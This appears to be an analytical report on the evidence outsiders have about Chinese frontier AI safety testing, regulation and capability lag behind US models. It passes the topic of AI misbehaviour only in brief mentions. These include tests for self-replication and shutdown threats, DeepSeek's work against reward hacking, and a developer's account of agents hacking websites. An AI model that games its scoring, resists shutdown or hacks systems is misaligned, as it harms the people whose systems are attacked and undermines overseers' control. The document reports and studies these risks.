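Chinese developers must assess their models, and officials see the results. The Interim Measures for generative AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China in 2023, require a company to register its model and pass a security assessment before releasing a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

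A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do this. It covers 31 categories of risk, from political content to unfair commercial behaviour, and sets requirements for training data, testing and monitoring after release. The standard is officially a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties, so companies have little choice but to follow it. Breaking the underlying laws can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service or, in serious cases, prison.

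A Chinese company sends its assessment to the regulator. The government keeps a registry of approved services, but the rules, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, don't require a company to publish its test results. A company can therefore comply fully with demanding rules and leave almost nothing for a foreign researcher to read. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

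There is little reason, though, to think that the regulator holds many unpublished tests for biological weapons or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese law found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addressed frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons, deceiving people and self-replication, but the evaluations it would require of developers cover only cyberattacks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an interview that ChinAI highlighted, she said the system relied mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

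*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written by people who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own, and that regulators still care most about information security and political content. The evidence is conversations with unnamed people, several of whom argued that American chip restrictions make safety worse by leaving labs with less computing power for testing. That may be partly true, but a company that wants more chips would have reason to make this argument either way.

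The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) points out. A company that announces a large *anquan* team may have hired people to stop models from helping terrorists, to protect its servers or to filter banned political topics. Foreign readers can overrate the company's work on catastrophic risks if they translate the word as "safety", or miss that work altogether if they assume the word always means censorship.

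Official guidance has moved towards catastrophic risks faster than binding rules have. The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is voluntary. In the second version, from September 2025, TC260 expanded its coverage of catastrophic risks and the dangers of open models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and called on developers to test regularly for loss of control. TC260 issued a third version in September 2026, and in the same month Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. If regulators require tests for these risks, there will be much stronger grounds for assuming that a silent Chinese company has tested.

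### Safety work that outsiders can read

Several Chinese organisations publish safety information that the companies do not. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Its researchers tested models from a range of developers for several of the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover. The cyber tests required a model to analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit on its own. The biology tests required it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, a skill that could help an untrained person trying to make a weapon. The researchers also measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology and whether they refused to share it.

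An updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered ten newly released models, including Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The researchers tested for self-replication, meaning whether a model could install a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. They added a scenario in which the model faces repeated shutdown threats. They also proposed a way to train models to be less vulnerable to persuasion.

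These reports fill part of the gap that the index found. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous a particular Z.ai model is can read a Chinese evaluation of it in English. But the reports do not show that Z.ai ran similar tests itself, or that it would have withheld the model if the results had been bad.

The laboratory and Concordia AI have also written the nearest thing China has to a model safety framework. The July 2025 document sets "yellow lines", which should lead a developer to add protections and oversight, and "red lines", which can mean restricting further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as an example for other developers to adopt. It does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it is no substitute for a framework that a company has promised to follow.

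Concordia AI also runs its own platform for monitoring frontier model risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from changes to the tests, because Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July.

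CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, anonymized most of its 2025 results for 15 Chinese coding models. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and invited companies to register for a new round of tests that summer. CAICT said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. If only companies that expect to pass sign up, the results will make the industry look safer than it is.

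State-affiliated researchers also give a sense of official priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think-tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. The think-tank also found that most coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

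Academic research is another source. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers per month on the safety of frontier AI, up from about six per month earlier in 2023. It identified 11 main research groups, mostly at universities. ByteDance had a team on the list, although staff in the United States had done the relevant work. These figures are more than two years old, and a count of papers is weak evidence of whether the findings reach the engineers who decide when a model is ready.

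In the industry commitments of December 2024, companies pledged testing that includes red-teaming and checks on whether models behave as intended. The July 2025 update added a pledge to look harder at the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The pledges are a modest reason to think that signatories are somewhat more likely to test than companies that promised nothing. The pledges Zhang and colleagues quote are to run tests, not to publish them, so a company could break its word without anyone outside noticing.

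The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, convened the session where companies updated these commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing organisations rather than a new laboratory with its own testers. Graylin and colleagues argue that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have asked the wrong question, since Beijing often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology across several bodies.

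Comparing what these bodies can do is more useful than comparing their names. CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies' cooperation, but OpenAI has confirmed that it gave both early access to GPT-5.5, and they tested its cyber and biological capabilities before the public could use it. Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the skills for such work, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. It would also be testing its competitors' models.

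### Do Chinese companies run tests they don't publish?

The most specific claim is about DeepSeek, which Zhang and colleagues say has reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, without disclosing the results. They rely on someone else's report for this. One of the paper's authors, writing separately in a personal capacity, cites an anonymous source who says DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability tests before releasing a model. The same author sees a less than one in five chance that DeepSeek's internal tests are state of the art.

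That figure is a personal judgement on a narrower question than whether DeepSeek tests at all. DeepSeek might try a few standard cyber exercises before a release without doing anything like the weeks of expert red-teaming that Anthropic or OpenAI describe. An anonymous claim should make a reader slightly more confident that DeepSeek runs some tests, but without dates, methods or results it doesn't help in judging their quality.

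DeepSeek published a safety report on R1, so it is not opposed to such disclosure on principle. For V4, however, the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluation. DeepSeek may have stopped testing, or it may have tested and seen no benefit in telling foreigners. Its regulators did not require it to publish, and an alarming result for a model that anyone can download might have strengthened the case in Washington for sanctions.

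The evidence about Z.ai is somewhat better. In the survey, it seems to have reported deliberately training a model to be good at a dangerous task before release, to see how bad the worst case could be. The test covered only deception and autonomous behaviour. This sort of test is particularly relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them in the same way. OpenAI said it had run such a test on its earlier open-weight model but not on GPT-5.5, which is closed. If the survey answer is Z.ai's and is accurate, at least one Chinese developer has run a relevant test that the reviewers' evidence sheet on its model does not mention.

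American companies also have private results. OpenAI told the institute that some outside evaluators prefer to keep their full findings confidential, including those from some government testing by CAISI and UK AISI. But OpenAI has said who tested the model and for which dangers. A Chinese developer could disclose the same information without helping attackers, and this would give outsiders something specific to ask about.

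### Disclosures since June 2026

The index's evidence is now six months old, and five of the seven main Chinese companies have disclosed more about safety since then, all within about three months. Concordia AI's newsletter covered Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In October it reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's methods for preventing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Later that month it covered Moonshot's limits on offensive cyber abilities. In November, Tencent described how it filtered Hy4's training data.

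Most of this concerns safeguards and organisation. Publishing what a model could do before safeguards were added, or stating in advance which test result would stop a release, is a different kind of disclosure. Under the index, a company that curbs its model's hacking skills would still lose marks if it did not report how skilled the model was beforehand.

Even so, these disclosures are indirect evidence of testing. A company can hardly know whether it has limited a model's cyber abilities unless it has measured them, so Moonshot and Tencent have probably run cyber evaluations of some kind. This reasoning does not extend to biological weapons or loss of control, where a company might have taken no precautions and measured nothing.

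As more Chinese companies publish, silence from the others also becomes stronger evidence that they have not run tests. In the illustrative example, where 30% of labs run tests, suppose the share of those labs that publish rose from 20% to 60%. The chance that a silent lab had tested would fall from 26% to about 15%. Different customs will then be a less convincing excuse for companies that still publish nothing.

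## The records, papers and visits that outsiders rely on

Outsiders piece together much of what they know about Chinese AI from company records, research papers, news reports and occasional visits. Even a company that publishes nothing about its safety tests has to file its chatbot with a regulator, advertise for engineers and, if its shares are publicly traded, tell investors where its revenue comes from. Hardly anyone produces this material for foreign safety researchers, so they can use it to answer some of their questions well and others not at all.

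### The generative AI registry

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), keeps a registry of public generative AI services that is the closest thing to a census of the Chinese industry. Zilan Qian analysed more than 6,000 of its records, running to November 2025, in *China's AI Landscape*.

The records come from two lists. One covers generative AI services, including new models and products that use someone else's model. The other covers "deep synthesis" algorithms, individual functions that generate text, images, audio or video. The second list stems from an older regulation, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* notes that most generative models, such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, went through registration under it.

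Published totals probably differ so much because there are two lists. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the CAC counted 748 services with a completed national filing by the end of 2025, plus 435 applications that call on a model already filed. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered generative tools in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month. At that rate the total would have reached about 5,500 to 5,800 by November, which is reasonably close to Qian's figure. None of these totals measures how many Chinese models are near the frontier.

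Qian found that private companies had filed most of the models every year since 2023. Among state-owned groups, China Mobile had three models, China Telecom five and the computer maker Inspur seven. State-affiliated bodies mostly filed narrow tools. Tongji University's civil engineering college registered CivilGPT, public hospitals had five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had seven customer-service assistants. Qian also describes local governments competing to attract AI companies with money, which helps explain why the filings cluster in certain places.

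Qian concludes that the industry is "a free-for-all, not a central plan". The filings are good evidence of who builds models but weaker evidence of who influences the builders, because a ministry can influence a private company through funding, permits or access to chips without filing a model itself. The count also gives CivilGPT the same weight as DeepSeek.

The registry is of little use for studying the frontier closely because it lists model families rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, so R1, which shook the stock market in January 2025, is not listed as a new model. Few developers refiled after an update. The registry also leaves out systems used only within companies, military research and services offered only abroad, because the CAC designed it to monitor AI's effect on public opinion within China.

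Entries also appear about three months late, because regulators usually take two to five months to process a new model. Qian could still see the effect of R1's release. New products built on existing models surged about three months after it, and newly developed models about six months after, roughly as one would expect if companies had rushed to use R1 or compete with it.

### Papers, accounts and advertisements

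Chinese companies write technical papers largely to build a reputation among other researchers. One Moonshot researcher told visitors that without open source "no-one knows who we are". That gives the company a reason to explain its successful methods in detail, but much less reason to describe its failures. Papers can also reveal who works with whom. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *ChinAI mood april 26 may 4 2026* (2026), points to a joint paper by Moonshot and Tsinghua University on handling the first stage of a model's work, when it processes the user's prompt. Xu treats it as an example of universities sending doctoral students to companies with more computing power.

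Published weights are harder to embellish than a paper. Anyone can confirm, for instance, that the food-delivery company Meituan has built a model with 560 billion parameters. Outsiders can also test the weights, and they can sometimes estimate the computing power used in training from details in a paper.

Stock-exchange filings are useful because companies can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) uses the financial reports of MiniMax and Z.ai to compare their businesses. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, while Z.ai earned 9.8%. Most of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer products such as Talkie, a companion app, whereas Z.ai got 73.7% of its revenue from running models on customers' own infrastructure. Foreign regulators therefore probably have much more influence over MiniMax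 than over Z.ai, a difference that is hard to guess from the companies' models.

These filings cover only part of the industry. Privately held companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance do not have to make them, and Alibaba and Tencent report on huge groups in which model development is one of many activities.

Job advertisements cover more companies, since private ones also need engineers. An advertisement has to describe the work accurately enough to attract the right people, so it may mention things that a press office would leave out. Wu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI collected postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with Nvidia's software, and for another post it preferred people who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's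 Ascend.

Job postings show what a company hopes to do, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show how many chips it has. They also found nothing about foreign cloud services, through which companies can rent chips abroad to get around American export controls. Some of their comparisons depend on how they treated missing information. Chinese postings asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience and American ones for 5.5, but the Chinese figure rises to 3.4 if postings that give no number are excluded.

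Procurement notices, in which public bodies announce what they are buying, could help outsiders trace AI sales to Chinese ministries or the military. But by May 2023 the Chinese authorities had restricted or cut off foreign users' access to these notices and other records, according to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

The Chinese-language press and social media provided one of the earliest clues to DeepSeek's resources, the 2022 WeChat post about its parent company's 10,000 Nvidia chips. But they face political pressure to be upbeat. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, urged state media to "mobilize the enthusiasm" of the public for AI. An awkward detail in a state newspaper may therefore deserve more attention than a report of a technical triumph, which is weak evidence.

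### Nine days in the laboratories

From late April to early May 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers spent nine days visiting AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. They met staff from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba, among others, and Xu also spent time with ByteDance's Seed. Several of the visitors published accounts, so readers can compare different impressions of the same trip.

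The visitors learned that many core researchers were doctoral students on internships of a year or two, with full access to data and computing power. Some laboratories said they used three of every five chips for research, one for the main training run and one for the refinement that follows. Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open models, reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that all the developers he asked about their tools used Anthropic's Claude to write software, although it is officially unavailable in China. Someone else told the visitors that Chinese benchmarks were unreliable and that staff judged new models by Western evaluations.

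These admissions are fairly credible because they do not flatter the hosts. Other remarks are harder to interpret. In Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI* (2026), a founder says their company is required to buy Huawei chips but does not use them. If this is common, sales figures overstate how much Chinese developers rely on Huawei. But Lambert heard people speak well of Huawei's chips for running finished models, and ByteDance's advertisement suggests that the company has a use for them. The founder's account may be accurate for one company but not typical of the rest.

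The visitors also heard about unpublished safety work. One developer who trained agents said the hardest part was stopping them from hacking websites, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a newsletter account by a British analyst of Chinese AI. The developer's team had written an internal safety framework and borrowed ideas from METR. This is modest evidence that some Chinese companies do more safety work than they disclose, though the account does not name the company or describe its tests. Technicians at Moonshot, however, called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study superintelligence when they had so little computing power.

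The visitors drew different conclusions from these conversations. Xu thought that researchers wanted AI to be safe but considered this the government's job. Lingua Sinica's author thought that companies carried the practical burden of safety themselves, because regulation lagged behind the technology. Both could be right if engineers fix their products' immediate faults and leave the wider consequences to the state.

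Lingua Sinica's author warned readers that the observations came from "sources doing their best to make a favorable impression". Coverage of the trip in The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, supports the warning. It quoted an anonymous person who had met the group. This person called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt them, and thought the hosts' technical experience was ahead of the visitors'.

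Some hosts may also have been careful about politics. Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, noticed that researchers at different companies gave almost the same modest answer when asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. They said they wanted AI to replace them. Yet the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have publicly stated much grander aims. Wang thinks the researchers chose the safest thing to say to Westerners who might write it down.

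Lambert at first attributed this reticence to humility. He later corrected his article to say that the system the researchers grew up in had also shaped their reticence. He was also struck by how well people at rival laboratories spoke of each other. A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories replied that the rivalry was real and that people had probably not wanted to show it to a visitor. The explanation is plausible, although anyone can claim such a job in a comment.

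Xu suspected that some laboratories might be using smuggled chips, but the visitors did not ask because, he wrote, they had "no interest in being naughty guests". Lambert heard many mentions of government help, but too few details to judge how much it mattered. The claim in Lingua Sinica that the CAC was taking a hands-off approach comes from a single late-night conversation. Informal evenings, such as the karaoke with investors in White's *Eight Days in China*, may produce franker talk, but readers cannot check it. Xu deliberately did not say which laboratory had told him what.

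Such tours have become common enough for Chinese commentators to discuss them as soft power. In the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals about the battle* (2026), a writer who accompanied foreign guests to a Shanghai institute describes a wall-sized ink painting that maps the AI industry as a landscape. When the guests asked why Huawei's chip stood at the mouth of a river, a staff member reminded them more than once that the painting was art, not an official statement of facts.

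### Plans, slogans and warnings

Official Chinese plans state goals in confident language that foreign readers can mistake for results. The government's AI+ initiative aims for AI to reach 70% penetration in key areas of life and infrastructure by 2027. Two people on the laboratory tour doubted it, and one put the present level at "not even at 10 percent". Lingua Sinica also reports that Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, had 345 million monthly users, about a quarter of the population. Neither figure measures quite the same thing as the plan's target, so they don't prove that the plan will fail. But the 70% is a target for officials, and it would be wrong to cite it as a forecast, let alone as a fact about Chinese society.

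RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) handles such targets more carefully. It reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy, then examines the possible obstacles. RAND expected state support to speed up Chinese progress but found some of it wasteful, including the way chips were divided among companies. It also found that export controls would keep computing power scarce.

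The CAC's regular announcements of the number of registered models can mislead in a similar way. Lingua Sinica argues that they feed the hype about Chinese AI. A rising total means companies have filed more services, many of which may be customer-service assistants.

Readers also have to know who issued a document and how much authority it has. A State Council regulation binds companies, a standards committee's framework may be voluntary, and a professor's article may represent only the professor's views. Lingua Sinica questioned whether the well-known statements on AGI by senior academics such as Andrew Yao reflected businesses' views at all, since the researchers on the tour rarely shared such concerns.

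A familiar warning can carry more weight when an authoritative outlet publishes it. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Chinese scientists had said similar things before. But the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

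The essay is good evidence that officials can now discuss this danger openly, but it does not require any company to test for loss of control. Treating it as a new policy would be the same mistake as treating the 70% target as if it had already been met.

### What has become harder to see

Chinese institutions have closed some sources to foreigners. On 1 April 2023 CNKI, the country's largest academic portal, cut off foreign users from its theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The financial data service Wind and the company databases Qichacha and TianYanCha also restricted foreign access around that time, according to a Reuters report carried by Kitco, *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023), which relied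 partly on unnamed sources. For people studying AI companies, losing ownership records probably matters more than losing theses, since Chinese AI researchers publish much of their work openly in English.

Researchers found ways around some of these barriers. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes people connecting through Chinese internet addresses or buying the files from vendors on the shopping site Taobao. These methods favour people who already read Chinese well.

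Chinese government websites are also hard to open from abroad, though this is often unintentional. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government sites from 14 locations worldwide in November 2025. In Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites loaded, compared with 46.7% in the Netherlands and about the same in most other foreign locations.

About half of Chinese government websites could not be reached from abroad, but Brussee found clear signs of deliberate blocking on only about 10%. Another 38% to 40% timed out, mostly because of poor connections into China. One failed request that Brussee traced passed back and forth between points inside the country until it expired. Some important sites are deliberately blocked, including those of Anhui province (since October 2022) and the Supreme People's Court's Chinese-language site (since September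 2023).

Brussee attributes the blocking of foreign visitors to cautious local officials rather than a national strategy. Superiors penalise these officials for leaks and security breaches on their websites, but nobody checks whether foreigners can open the pages. Chinese authorities also worry that foreigners can learn sensitive information by combining many individually harmless documents. Brussee concedes that this evidence about motives is circumstantial.

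Researchers can get round blocked web addresses, but that doesn't help when officials never publish a document. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report by the Berlin think-tank MERICS, found that the share of State Council policy documents made public fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022. Restrictions seemed to be growing fastest in technology policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology decided not to publish its five-year plan for science and innovation, which was due in 2022. MERICS expects official information to be published more selectively but not to disappear, because the government needs citizens and businesses to know the rules. This makes it more important for researchers to notice what is missing.

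The Chinese state has also made it harder for some AI researchers to travel, although the published law is narrower than reports suggest. State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger industrial or technological security. Mondaq's legal analysis, *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841*, says that a ban requires a violation and that nobody can be barred solely because of their occupation or employer. This contradicts Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*, which says that merely possessing sensitive knowledge could lead to a ban.

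Chinese officials say the order does not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). But a ban can come without notice, and The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* says the order sets no time limit for bans on export-control grounds. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applied its new powers only once there were cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). A second published measure, which took effect on 1 July, restricts companies from sending technical staff abroad as part of overseas investments, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

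The stricter limits on individual researchers are known only from press reports. In May 2026 unnamed sources told Bloomberg that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which said it was unclear how many people this affected. Neither the companies nor the industry ministry commented. In September Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two detailed reports from one news agency make some kind of restriction likely, but they don't show how often officials refuse a trip.

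If the reports are right, foreign researchers will meet fewer senior Chinese engineers at conferences abroad and will depend more on visits that the companies host. That would be a loss for safety research, because engineers at conferences may discuss failed experiments that their companies would never publish.

Some companies are also keeping their best models closed. During the 2026 tour, several laboratories told Xu that they would not openly release models of a trillion parameters or more. Most people couldn't run a model that large on their own machines, so the laboratories preferred to charge for access. Others thought they had to release an open model of that size to be taken seriously. Since then, Alibaba has kept its flagship closed, while Moonshot and Tencent have released theirs. The evidence therefore shows that particular companies are becoming less open, but not that the whole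 industry is.

Western governments and companies have also put up barriers. Brussee notes that the United States blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from various government and military websites. The United States has also imposed visa restrictions on Chinese nationals in strategic industries, according to Outlook India. A Chinese engineer invited to a workshop in California might therefore need permission from both governments. The Australian institute advises Western countries not to copy China's controls on researchers, but it recommends security safeguards for research, which could make joint projects slower to arrange.

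Westerners have reasons to hesitate about travelling to China. The US government warns travellers that China can stop them from leaving without giving them a fair process. In June 2026 the Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province. The US government calls the detention wrongful, while the Chinese authorities say Min Zin is suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case had no reported connection with AI, but a researcher planning to ask Chinese engineers about military uses of their models would probably consider it before travelling.

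## How far behind released Chinese models are, and why estimates differ

In 2026 some analysts thought the best Chinese models were nearly level with American ones, while others put them as much as eight months behind. They mostly looked at the same few models, and disagreed mainly because they measured different abilities and converted scores into a gap differently. The usual measure, which covers only released models, is capability lag, the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a leading model that performed equally well.

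### The estimates side by side

CAISI (2026) published one of the longest estimates after testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek gave a shorter lag for the same model. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was less far behind. That month the British government's testers, UK AISI, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates the lag only for hacking ability.

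Many people cite Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month average lag, which covers the three years ending in December 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI published a separate figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This nearly compares China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's best.

Two well-known estimates express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed". In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said the American lead was at a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

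The most recent estimates of the gap in months come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, *China's AI runs on American chips* from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* from ChinaTalk.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
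| Stanford AI Index | 2026 | Users' votes between chatbots | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 Pro, by its own account | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro, 16 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 15 benchmarks | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
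| The Business Times | October 2026 | Scores on one benchmark, LiveBench | 3% |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Review of other people's estimates | 6 to 7 months |

Nearly all the estimates in months fall between four and eight, so they agree better than the public argument suggests. Only the two percentages make the gap look negligible.

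### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

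The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of solving it, and a more able model has a higher chance. CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each subject area counts equally, as does each benchmark within an area.

The gap between two models is easiest to express in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The method therefore assumes that the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

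CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were roughly 14 times V4 Pro's.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a task, not to the number of tasks solved. If GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro has about an 88% chance. If GPT-5.5's chance is 90%, V4 Pro's is 39%, and if GPT-5.5's is 50%, V4 Pro's is only 7%. The two models therefore look almost equal on easy tests and far apart on hard ones, and the results fit this pattern. On each of three mathematics tests, V4 Pro got 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 got between 96% and 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro got 46% and GPT-5.5 got 79%.

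To convert a score into a lag in months, CAISI looks for the earlier American model that performed about as well. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's successive record-holders and compares the lines, which again puts the United States about eight months ahead.

The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The estimate is less precise than this margin suggests, because the margin doesn't account for how the result could change with a different choice of tests.

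CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of tests can affect the estimated lag. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and it performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which gives a lag of six months. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test on which V4 Pro had done badly. It was the only test of abstract reasoning in the published results for V4 Pro, so it may have carried a fifth of the total weight. Some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six could come from dropping it.

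The speed of American progress also affects how a gap in points converts to months. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999 in CAISI's May results, about 200 points above V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 came out eleven weeks later and scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was close to the frontier in February, more than half of the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro opened in those eleven weeks. A Chinese company could therefore fall much further behind in ability without its lag in months changing much.

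### Why a 2.7% gap is misleading

The AI Index took its figure from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The best American model, rated about 1,460, was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, a gap of 2.7% (39 divided by 1,460).

Dividing the gap by the rating gives a meaningless percentage because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the votes and rankings would stay the same, but the same 39 points would be a gap of only 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.5%.

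With a 39-point lead on this scale, the leading model's expected share of votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, compared with 50% if voters had no preference. Most people would struggle to notice that difference in a short conversation, so "effectively closed" is a fair description of what Arena's voters experienced. But the votes are not evidence that the models are equally good at research mathematics or hacking, which few voters are likely to test.

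Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3% has a different weakness. It comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. If these scores are percentages, they have a meaningful zero, so 3% is a correct description of the gap. But it is also correct that DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more of the available marks than Anthropic's (18.9% against 16.6%). Neither figure shows how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. The Business Times also reported that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

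### One model, several different gaps

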